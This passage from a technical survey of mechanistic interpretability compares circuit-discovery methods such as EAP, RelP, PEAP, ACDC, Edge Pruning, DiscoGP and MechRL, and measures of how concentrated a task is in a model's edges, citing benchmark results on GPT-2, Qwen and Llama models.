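The correction would not help in the $\min(s, 1)$ example, because the curve at $s = 3$ has no curvature either. It also takes more compute than exact ablation, because the second term needs its own backward pass for every component, whereas ablating the component needs only one forward pass. Edges would require even more compute, because $H\delta$ depends on both the sender and the receiver, so the calculation no longer splits into 157 differences and 445 gradients. For edge scoring, the diagnosis is therefore more useful than the correction. Where the estimates look doubtful, it may be better to run the exact ablation.

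### Changing the backward pass

A cheaper approach is to keep the single backward pass but alter how it treats the nonlinear parts of the model. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The score is still a product of two factors:

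$$\hat{I}^{\,\text{RelP}} = (a - \tilde{a})^\top \rho,$$

where $a$ and $\tilde{a}$ are the component's clean and corrupted outputs and $\rho$ is the coefficient.

To compute $\rho$, RelP runs the model forward as usual, then treats three quantities as constants in the backward pass: the scale factor in layer normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which an MLP's activation function multiplies its input. The score therefore no longer extrapolates from how these quantities would respond to a tiny change. Some newer models also multiply two signals inside each MLP block. RelP halves the gradient there, because both signals would otherwise receive full credit for the same product.

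Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The corrupted prompts swapped the two people's roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact ablation and RelP had 0.956, although both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP improved on attribution patching by a large margin for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but by less for attention outputs.

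Freezing the attention weights may partly explain the smaller gains. A head's queries and keys affect its output only through those weights. If the weights are constant, no gradient reaches the queries and keys, and every edge into them scores zero. In the graph with 32,491 edges, 20,880 (64%) would score zero, including those through which the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit turn the name movers' attention away from "John". RelP applied in this strict form can therefore rank the edges that affect what a head copies, but not those that affect where it attends.

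In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to edges between single MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Letting the gradient pass through other MLP blocks between the two neurons gives a total effect, so the score for the edge from A to C includes what travels from A through B to C. Blocking those paths gives the direct effect, which matches the definition of an edge. On a grammatical agreement task, the direct version gave more faithful circuits than the total version or integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues also report that RelP was the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark, using one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients used ten.

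Like EAP, RelP can take its slopes from either the clean or the corrupted run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes them from the corrupted run, which estimates how much performance returns when a component's clean value is restored. Taking them from the clean run instead estimates how much performance is lost without that component. In the $\min(s, 1)$ example, ordinary gradients give 3 for the recovery and 0 for the loss, although the exact value of both is 1.

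### Scoring without corrupted prompts

All of these scores depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed spectral circuit analysis, which does not use a corrupted prompt. It assumes that the model processes paraphrases of a prompt with the same parts, while differences in wording average out.

The method uses gradients with respect to the model's weights rather than its activations. For each of 12 tasks, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took 100 prompts and averaged the gradients over five paraphrases of each. They grouped the weights by layer and type, keeping attention and MLP weights separate. Within each group, they used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients. A head's score is its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights and multiplied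 by a measure of how consistently its group's gradients point the same way.

In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and EAP-IG did equally well. On the six tasks in the main comparison, the new rankings were about as good as or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. Rankings based only on the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so most of the useful information came from the shared directions.

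The method still relies partly on contrast. Its loss for IOI and similar tasks compares a right answer with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues used corrupted activations to test the rankings. The method also scores heads and MLP weight matrices rather than edges. A weight gradient describes how performance would change if training adjusted the weights, which is only indirect evidence about what would happen if the component's output were removed.

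### Helpful and harmful edges

Spectral scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a component helps or hurts. EAP scores show this by their sign, so edges from the negative name movers, for example, may have negative scores.

Researchers rank signed scores by either absolute value or positive value, and the choice affects what the circuit represents. Suppose a model has three edges with scores of +2, −1.5 and +0.3, their effects add up, and performance is zero without them. The full model's performance is 0.8. If a circuit may keep two edges, ranking by absolute value selects +2 and −1.5, which gives a performance of 0.5. Ranking by positive value selects +2 and +0.3, which gives 2.3, almost three times the performance of the full model.

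Ranking edges by positive value is suitable for finding those that produce the best performance. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value because it is suitable for explaining what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

Signs also matter when researchers average over prompts. An edge might always favour the first-named person in an IOI sentence, which helps when that person is the right answer and hurts when the other one is. Over a balanced set of prompts, its signed scores average to zero, although it affects every answer. Averaging absolute scores would still rank this edge highly, but it also stops random errors from cancelling, so even an edge with no real effect gets a positive average.

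### Scores at separate token positions

The same cancellation can happen within a single prompt, because EAP sums an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues give the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at the next. Its total is zero, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Summing can also favour edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 2 and 0 ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both positions, even though the first has the largest effect at any single position.

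To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small for IOI with and without cancellation across positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges, while lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed in only 3.9%. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%. Cancellation therefore most affects the highest-ranked edges, which a small circuit depends on.

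Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the attention edges between positions. For the value at an earlier position $t'$, PEAP swaps in the corrupted value vector and recalculates the head's output at position $t$. If $z$ is the original output and $z^*$ the new one, the estimated damage is

$$(z - z^*)^\top \nabla_z m.$$

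PEAP does the same for keys and queries. It recalculates the attention weights after the swap, so it captures the nonlinear response inside the head exactly and uses a linear estimate only for what happens afterwards. This avoids the problem with strict RelP, which treats the attention weights as fixed.

Treating positions separately is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token of one sentence may have a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans. The label "subject" covers the word "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and would cover the two-word phrase "Black Plague" in another sentence. They add up the scores within each span and average the totals across prompts. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write the labels. When it was told which tokens most affected the studied model's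 output, circuits based on its labels were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits for the same faithfulness. Part of this reduction comes from how the graph is defined, since an ordinary circuit must keep an edge at every position or at none. PEAP does not remove cancellation entirely, because it still adds signed scores within a span and averages them over prompts. An edge that always favours the first-named person could therefore disappear from the ranking.

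### Every other edge stays in place

An exact score measures the effect of removing one edge while all the others stay intact, and EAP estimates the same quantity. In a circuit, by contrast, nearly all the other edges are removed. The input variant of EAP-IG is a partial exception because it measures slopes while the rest of the model is partly corrupted, but it still gives each edge the same score whichever other edges a circuit keeps.

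An edge can therefore score low because another edge compensates for its removal, much as the backup heads in the IOI circuit compensate for missing name movers. Two edges that can replace each other may both score near zero, even if the model fails the task when both are removed.

Single-edge scores can also count the same contribution more than once. If a signal passes through three edges in a row and has no other route, cutting any one of them removes it. Each edge then gets credit for the whole signal, so the three scores add up to three times the effect of removing all three edges together.

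Zhang and Wang show that this missing information would appear in a term, $\delta_i^\top H_{ij} \delta_j$, that is added when two components are ablated together. The term depends on both changes and appears in neither component's own score. Measuring all these terms for GPT-2 small would mean considering about 528 million pairs of its 32,491 edges.

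## Choosing a set of edges together

Ranking edges by their separate scores can select the wrong circuit even when every score is exact. Suppose a task uses three edges, A, B and C, and performance is $\max(a, b) + \tfrac{1}{2}c$, where each variable is 1 when its edge is intact and 0 when it is missing. Edges A and B carry the same signal, so either one is enough. The full model scores 1.5.

| Edge | Damage when removed from the full model | Gain when added to an empty circuit |
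|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a circuit can keep only one edge, the best choice is A or B, which gives a performance of 1, but ranking by damage selects C, which gives 0.5. If it can keep two, the best choice is C with either A or B, which gives 1.5, but ranking by gain selects A and B, which together give 1.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in the IOI circuit. When the researchers ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they repeated the test while holding random selections of later heads at their clean values, so that those heads could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

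Scoring whole sets would avoid the problem, but GPT-2 small has about $10^{738}$ possible circuits of 300 edges, so a search can only try a tiny fraction of them.

### Cutting back from the output

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which still removes one edge at a time but tests each edge in the partly cut graph rather than in the full model. Let $G$ be the full graph and $H$ the part that remains after the cuts so far.

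1. Start with $H = G$ and visit the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges in turn. Ablate edge $e$ and run the model again.
3. Cut $e$ for good if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Working backwards saves effort because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed too.

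The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each cut can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. At $\tau = 0.00398$, Conmy and colleagues kept 443 of 32,923 edges for IOI (the 32,923 includes the placeholder edges inside each head). The other 32,480 cuts could in principle have raised the divergence by as much as 129, while choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of about 0.69. Most edges have almost no effect, so the real rise is far smaller, but one has to measure it after making the cuts.

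ACDC also never restores an edge that it has cut, so the result can depend on the order in which it visits edges. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP block outputs 1 if either of two heads does. ACDC cut the edge from whichever head it visited first and kept the other. The remaining edge is sufficient but not necessary, because the intact model can use the other head instead. Gradient scores do worse here because the slope is zero for both edges, so neither looks important. Order also mattered in a trained two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, where ACDC found better circuits when it visited each layer's heads in increasing order of index rather than the usual decreasing order.

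The choice of performance measure also causes problems. When an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference on IOI, the difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the hand-made circuit. ACDC also never found the negative name movers this way, because removing them increases the logit difference. When it used the divergence instead, it found them only at low thresholds, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

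The main obstacle is compute, since each tested edge needs a forward pass on every prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small using one H100 GPU, and it took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is about the largest model with reported ACDC circuits in this literature.

### Learning a gate for every edge

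A faster approach is to let gradient descent adjust all the gates at once. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, freezes the model's weights and lets each edge's gate $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that an edge can carry a mixture of its clean and corrupted values. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, C) + \lambda_1 (t - \rho) + \lambda_2 (t - \rho)^2,$$

where $C$ is the gated model, $\rho$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target for that share, which rises during training. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change during training, to keep pressure on the gates while the circuit is too large. Each component has a gate of its own as well, which can close all its outgoing edges together. Without these extra gates, training had difficulty reaching very small circuits.

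A finished circuit needs gates that are fully open or fully closed, but simply rounding the trained gates can ruin the circuit. In the earlier example, performance is $\min(s, 1)$ and one edge supplies a signal of strength 3. A gate of 1/3 already gives full performance, so a penalty on the gate's size would push it down to 1/3. Rounding would then close the gate, and performance would fall to 0. Li and Janson warn that gates trained directly tend to get stuck at such intermediate values.

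Edge Pruning reduces this risk by adding noise. At each step it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each gate and sets

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log\alpha$ is what training adjusts. The stretching and clipping in the second formula make exact zeros and ones possible. At $\log\alpha = 0$, only about 5% of draws are exactly 0 or 1. At $\log\alpha = 5$, the gate is fully open in 98% of draws, and at −5 it is fully closed in 98%. The sparsity term counts gates that are not fully closed, so a gate at 1/3 saves nothing over a gate at 1. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each gate into a yes or a no.

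Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI with circuits that kept 3.4% of the edges. Each cell gives the circuit's divergence from the full model and the method's running time.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

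Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so its running time barely depends on the number of prompts. The comparison used plain EAP, although EAP-IG usually gives better rankings. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B and found circuits with less than 0.04% of the edges. They needed 32 H100 GPUs because keeping a separate residual total for every receiver took so much memory.

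### Sampling whole circuits

Uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method, learns a probability for each edge instead of a gate value. If $\theta_k$ is the probability that edge $k$ belongs to the circuit, training should raise $\theta_k$ when including the edge lowers the loss. Comparing random circuits with and without edge $k$ would give a noisy estimate of this effect, because most of the variation in the loss would come from the thousands of other edges.

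Li and Janson therefore draw the other edges at random, open edge $k$ by a random amount $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1, and take the gradient there. For any fixed choice of the other edges,

$$L(\alpha_k = 1) - L(\alpha_k = 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\, d\alpha_k = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha_k \sim \mathrm{Unif}(0,1)}\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}\right],$$

where $L$ is the circuit's loss. The average gradient therefore equals the full effect of opening the edge. This is the same path average that integrated gradients uses, except that the rest of the model is a random circuit rather than the intact network. As training makes some circuits more likely, the estimates increasingly reflect how useful each edge is within those circuits. If several edges are partly open in the same run, the formula no longer gives the exact effect for completely open and closed edges.

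### Requiring the rest of the model to fail

None of these methods penalises a circuit for leaving out one of two redundant edges. DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues introduced, adds such a penalty. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first term is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer with all other edges set to zero. For the second term, DiscoGP reverses every gate, leaving only the edges outside the circuit, and compares the output with a uniform distribution over the possible answers. This term is lowest when those edges give every possible answer the same probability. The third term is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$ over the edges, where $l_i$ is the number that training adjusts for edge $i$.

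DiscoGP's gates are always 0 or 1 when the model runs. The method adds random noise to $l_i$, passes the result through a sigmoid and opens the gate if the value exceeds 0.5. Thresholding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of the sigmoid value instead, which is called the straight-through estimator. With the noise Yu and colleagues chose, the gate opens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, so the sparsity term equals the expected edge density.

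The tests used zero ablation in GPT-2 small and covered both the circuit alone and the model without the circuit. In the factual task, the model completes sentences such as "The capital city of Canada is".

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit alone | Accuracy of model without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
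| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Factual recall | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual recall | DiscoGP | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.3% |

The last column gives mixed evidence on whether the chosen edges are necessary. On IOI, removing ACDC's edges brought the model closer to chance than removing DiscoGP's did, although ACDC's search doesn't require removal to have this effect. On agreement, the 21% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two words, so the model without those edges systematically preferred the wrong word.

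The completeness term also doesn't require the damage to be specific to the task, so an edge that is necessary for almost every task would satisfy it just as well.

DiscoGP can also learn gates for individual weights. Using both edge and weight gates, it found a circuit that performed IOI perfectly with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights. Removing this circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 49.2%. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has since applied the method to speech models.

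### Combining scores with a search

Attribution scores take little compute and learned gates give better circuits, so several researchers have combined them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) argues for the combination because EAP can miss interactions between components, while Edge Pruning captures more of them but uses more memory.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's gates. They ranked each layer's edges by absolute score, converted the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, and then trained for 1,000 steps. They also averaged the scores of three EAP variants, and then averaged those three with the trained gates.

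They tested on the MIB benchmark, using IOI in two models and a multiple-choice task in one. One of the benchmark's measures is roughly the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, which can exceed 1 if a circuit outperforms the full model. The other is the average distance from the full model's performance, so lower is better.

| Method | Average faithfulness | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
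| EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The combined methods found circuits that favour the right answer more strongly but match the model's own behaviour no better. The comparison lacks an Edge Pruning run from ordinary starting values, so it doesn't show how much the scores contributed.

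Another team in the same competition, Nikankin and colleagues, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. They also replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds one edge at a time, with integer linear programming, which finds the best set of edges as a whole under the given constraints.

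*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination raised average faithfulness over EAP-IG in seven of nine model-task pairs. The distance from the full model improved in three pairs, stayed the same in three and worsened in three. In the worst case, multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.14 to 0.45. The published scores don't show how much each of the three changes in the combination contributed. Integer linear programming can't represent redundancy between edges if its objective is a sum of their separate scores, so in the example with edges A, B and C it would make the same mistakes as a ranking.

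*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a new ranking that has to work at every circuit size. At each training step, the method draws a random size $k$ and sets each gate to $\sigma(S_i + c_k)$, where $S_i$ is the edge's learned score and the constant $c_k$ makes the gates add up to $k$. One run therefore produces nested circuits of all sizes. The paper proves that the average result of a single step of plain gradient descent is equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so the later steps in effect rescore the edges as the circuit changes. The method scored 5.6 on the MIB leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a score that high means its circuits often have a far larger logit difference than the full model, the same overshoot that ranking by positive value can produce.

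Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner optimises necessity directly, although it selects attention heads rather than edges. It draws sets of heads, measures the damage from ablating each whole set, and makes the more damaging sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, which exposes backup heads, and shrink during training. In all three models tested, this schedule gave better results than training on single heads throughout.

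### A search learned by reinforcement

All these methods start again for each new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained one policy to find circuits for many tasks in GPT-2 small. The policy is a small neural network that begins with the 3,000 edges ranked highest by EAP-IG. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

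$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\; \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ is faithfulness and $\tau$ is now the faithfulness target. The weight $\lambda$ is large, so cutting edges pays only while faithfulness stays near or above the target.

Khadka measured $f$ by the divergence from the full model and compared the number of edges each method needed to reach $f = 0.9$. If a method did not reach that value, the table shows the value it did reach. In the Greater-than task, a correct answer is a year later than the one in the prompt.

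| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Country capitals | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

In the first two columns, scoring edges separately works about as well as ACDC's search for greater-than and acronyms. But it requires almost five times as many edges for IOI, and more than nine times as many for multiple choice.

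MechRL's circuits were larger than ACDC's on nine of the ten tasks. But they were at least as faithful as circuits made of the same number of top-scoring edges on nine of the ten. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in each MechRL circuit would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by score, and removing these edges lowered faithfulness on nine tasks. The policy also worked on seven tasks outside its training set, though the table's results for acronyms, multiple choice and country capitals were obtained after some extra training on each.

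Khadka claims no saving in compute. Training took about 600,000 forward passes, and each new task takes about 2,500 more, or over 40,000 with the extra training. ACDC needed between 3,400 and 20,000 passes per task. The starting set of 3,000 edges also limits the method. Khadka left out the task of continuing repeated sequences because it would have needed about 16,000 edges.

### What each method optimises

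| Method | What it optimises | Main compute | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | A small rise in divergence at each cut | A forward pass per edge tested | Pythia-1.4b |
| Edge Pruning | Low divergence at a target size | A training run per size | CodeLlama-13B |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Low average loss over random circuits | A training run | GPT-2 small |
| DiscoGP | A small circuit that works alone and whose removal breaks the task | A training run that tests both the circuit and the rest | GPT-2 small |
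| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | Same as Edge Pruning | Scoring plus 1,000 training steps | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Sign filtering and integer programming | The best selection from stable edge scores | Repeated scoring and a solver | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Matryoshka attribution | High performance averaged over all sizes | One training run for all sizes | Llama-3.1-8B |
| JuntaLearner (heads only) | Large damage when the set is removed | One training run for all sizes | Llama-3.1-8B |
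| MechRL | Few edges above a faithfulness target | 600,000 passes once, then 2,500 per task | GPT-2 small |

Only DiscoGP and JuntaLearner optimise for necessity. The other methods select edges that are sufficient, or that at least preserve performance, so their objectives don't reward keeping a second edge that performs the same function as the first.

A more powerful search can also find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the weights of the two-layer model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences. They then searched the shuffled model for circuits that reproduced the original model's output. Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns a gate for each component, still reduced the divergence from that output, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues concluded that it was somewhat more prone than ACDC to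 finding circuits that don't exist. DiscoGP also combines learned gates with zero ablation, so part of its circuits' accuracy could come from the search.

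## Ways to measure concentration

A search returns either a circuit or a ranking of edges that researchers can cut off at any size. They must then reduce this result to a number to measure how concentrated the task is. The usual measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Four measures

Most of the measures compare a circuit with the full model. Let $m(C)$ be the performance when only the edges in circuit $C$ are intact, $m(N)$ the performance of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with every edge ablated. Faithfulness is

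$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every edge ablated. The logit difference has no upper or lower limit, so faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Smallest circuit | The fewest edges with $f(C) \geq \tau$, for a target such as $\tau = 0.9$ |
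| Faithfulness curve | $f(C_k)$ at every size $k$, where $C_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked edges |
| Removal count | The fewest edges whose ablation from the intact model destroys a set share of performance, such as 80% |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \lvert s_i \rvert)^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the score of edge $i$ |

The size of the smallest circuit is the easiest measure to interpret, but there are far too many possible circuits for anyone to find the smallest with certainty. Elimadi (2026) points out in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* that a published size is only the smallest that a particular algorithm found. The size also depends on the target, and a circuit that reaches 90% can be much larger than one that reaches 89%.

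Using the faithfulness curve doesn't require choosing a target, because the curve covers every circuit size. But two curves can cross, so researchers who want to rank them usually reduce each one to an area. The area doesn't show the size at which the circuit starts to work, and it depends on whether the size axis is linear or logarithmic.

The removal count can miss edges that have backups, because ablating them one at a time does little damage. It can also be small for reasons unrelated to the task. If a few edges are essential to everything the model does, removing them will break any task.

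The participation ratio estimates an effective number of edges from the scores alone. For scores of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is

$$\frac{(7+1+1+1)^2}{7^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{100}{52} \approx 1.9,$$

while four equal scores give exactly 4. However, the ratio doesn't test whether any circuit works, and small scoring errors can add up. Suppose one edge of GPT-2 small scores 1 and the other 32,490 score 0.0001 each. The ratio is then about 18, even if all the small scores are errors.

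### Sufficiency and necessity

The smallest circuit measures sufficiency and the removal count measures necessity. Two toy models, each with two edges whose values are $a$ and $b$, show how much these measures can differ. In the first, each edge supplies 1 and performance is $\min(a + b, 1)$. In the second, a signal must pass through both edges, so performance is $a \times b$.

| Intact edges | $\min(a + b, 1)$ | $a \times b$ |
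|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, either edge alone is sufficient, but removing both loses everything, so the smallest circuit has one edge and the removal count is two. The second model needs both edges, so its smallest circuit has two edges and its removal count is one. With 100 edges instead of two, the smallest circuit and removal count would be 1 and 100 for the first model, and 100 and 1 for the second. A task with a small circuit can therefore be much harder to break than a task with a large one.

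The participation ratio doesn't resolve this problem. If the scores measure the damage from removing one edge, both edges in the first model score zero and the ratio is undefined. If they measure the gain from adding one edge to an empty circuit, the ratio is 2, even though one edge is enough.

Edge ablation and circuit localisation measures constrain each other. If ablating a set of edges removes 80% of performance, every circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2 must contain at least one edge from that set. This holds only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse, an assumption that can fail in real models because some edges work against the right answer.

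To put necessity on the same scale as faithfulness, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, $N \setminus C$. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues report $f(N \setminus C)$ under the name "completeness", for which 0 is the best score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the damage, which they call "kill":

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(N \setminus C).$$

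A circuit containing only edge A has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0 in the first toy model, and the reverse in the second.

The distinction affects which method looks best. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka attribution on attention heads, across 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution found the more faithful circuits in eight of them, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill in 12. Each method did better on the measure its training optimises.

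Vaidyanathan and colleagues also subtract the average damage to the model's other tasks from the kill, because a high kill doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest by signed score matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. But on three tasks the difference was negative, meaning that removing the heads hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the target. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for several tasks.

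### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, tests sufficiency. It covers four models and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic on numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an Easy and a Challenge set. It includes only models that get at least 75% of a task right. It uses interchange ablation, and $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt.

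MIB summarises the faithfulness curve in two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_p)\,dp, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_p)\right| dp,$$

where $C_p$ is the circuit with a share $p$ of the edges. A high CPR means that the circuits favour the right answer strongly. A low CMD means that they favour it about as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark approximates both integrals from circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges.

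Arad and colleagues published scores for the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, in which three teams submitted eight methods. The table compares the best submissions with the input variant of EAP-IG. No team submitted circuits for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC.

| Model and task | CMD, random edges | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, best entry | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 2.43 |
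| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
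| Gemma-2-2B, ARC Easy | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | – | 1.04 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Challenge | 0.74 | 0.22 | – | 0.98 | – |

A ranking would score 0.75, as random edges do, if its faithfulness were zero at every size up to 50% and then rose in a straight line to 1 at 100%. So a random half of GPT-2 small's edges appears to do almost none of the IOI task.

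EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 on the same task can't come from the same circuits, because if faithfulness averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85. The circuits behind the CPR were presumably ranked by positive score and those behind the CMD by absolute score.

EAP-IG has its worst CMD, 0.22, on ARC Challenge, the hardest task. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP reduced this to 0.15. But averaged over the five tasks they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, RelP and plain EAP both scored 0.08.

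Circuits made of edges match the full model much better than circuits made of whole components. In the same comparison, the edge version of EAP-IG scored between 0.00 and 0.22, and the component version between 0.18 and 0.67, where lower is better. Part of this gap arises because MIB measures a circuit's size by counting each component as all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a single layer-0 head accounts for 1.26% of the edges, so a component circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't include any layer-0 head. Component circuits sometimes score better on CPR, where higher is better. For multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, Arad and colleagues list 1.87 for component circuits and 1.05 for edge circuits.

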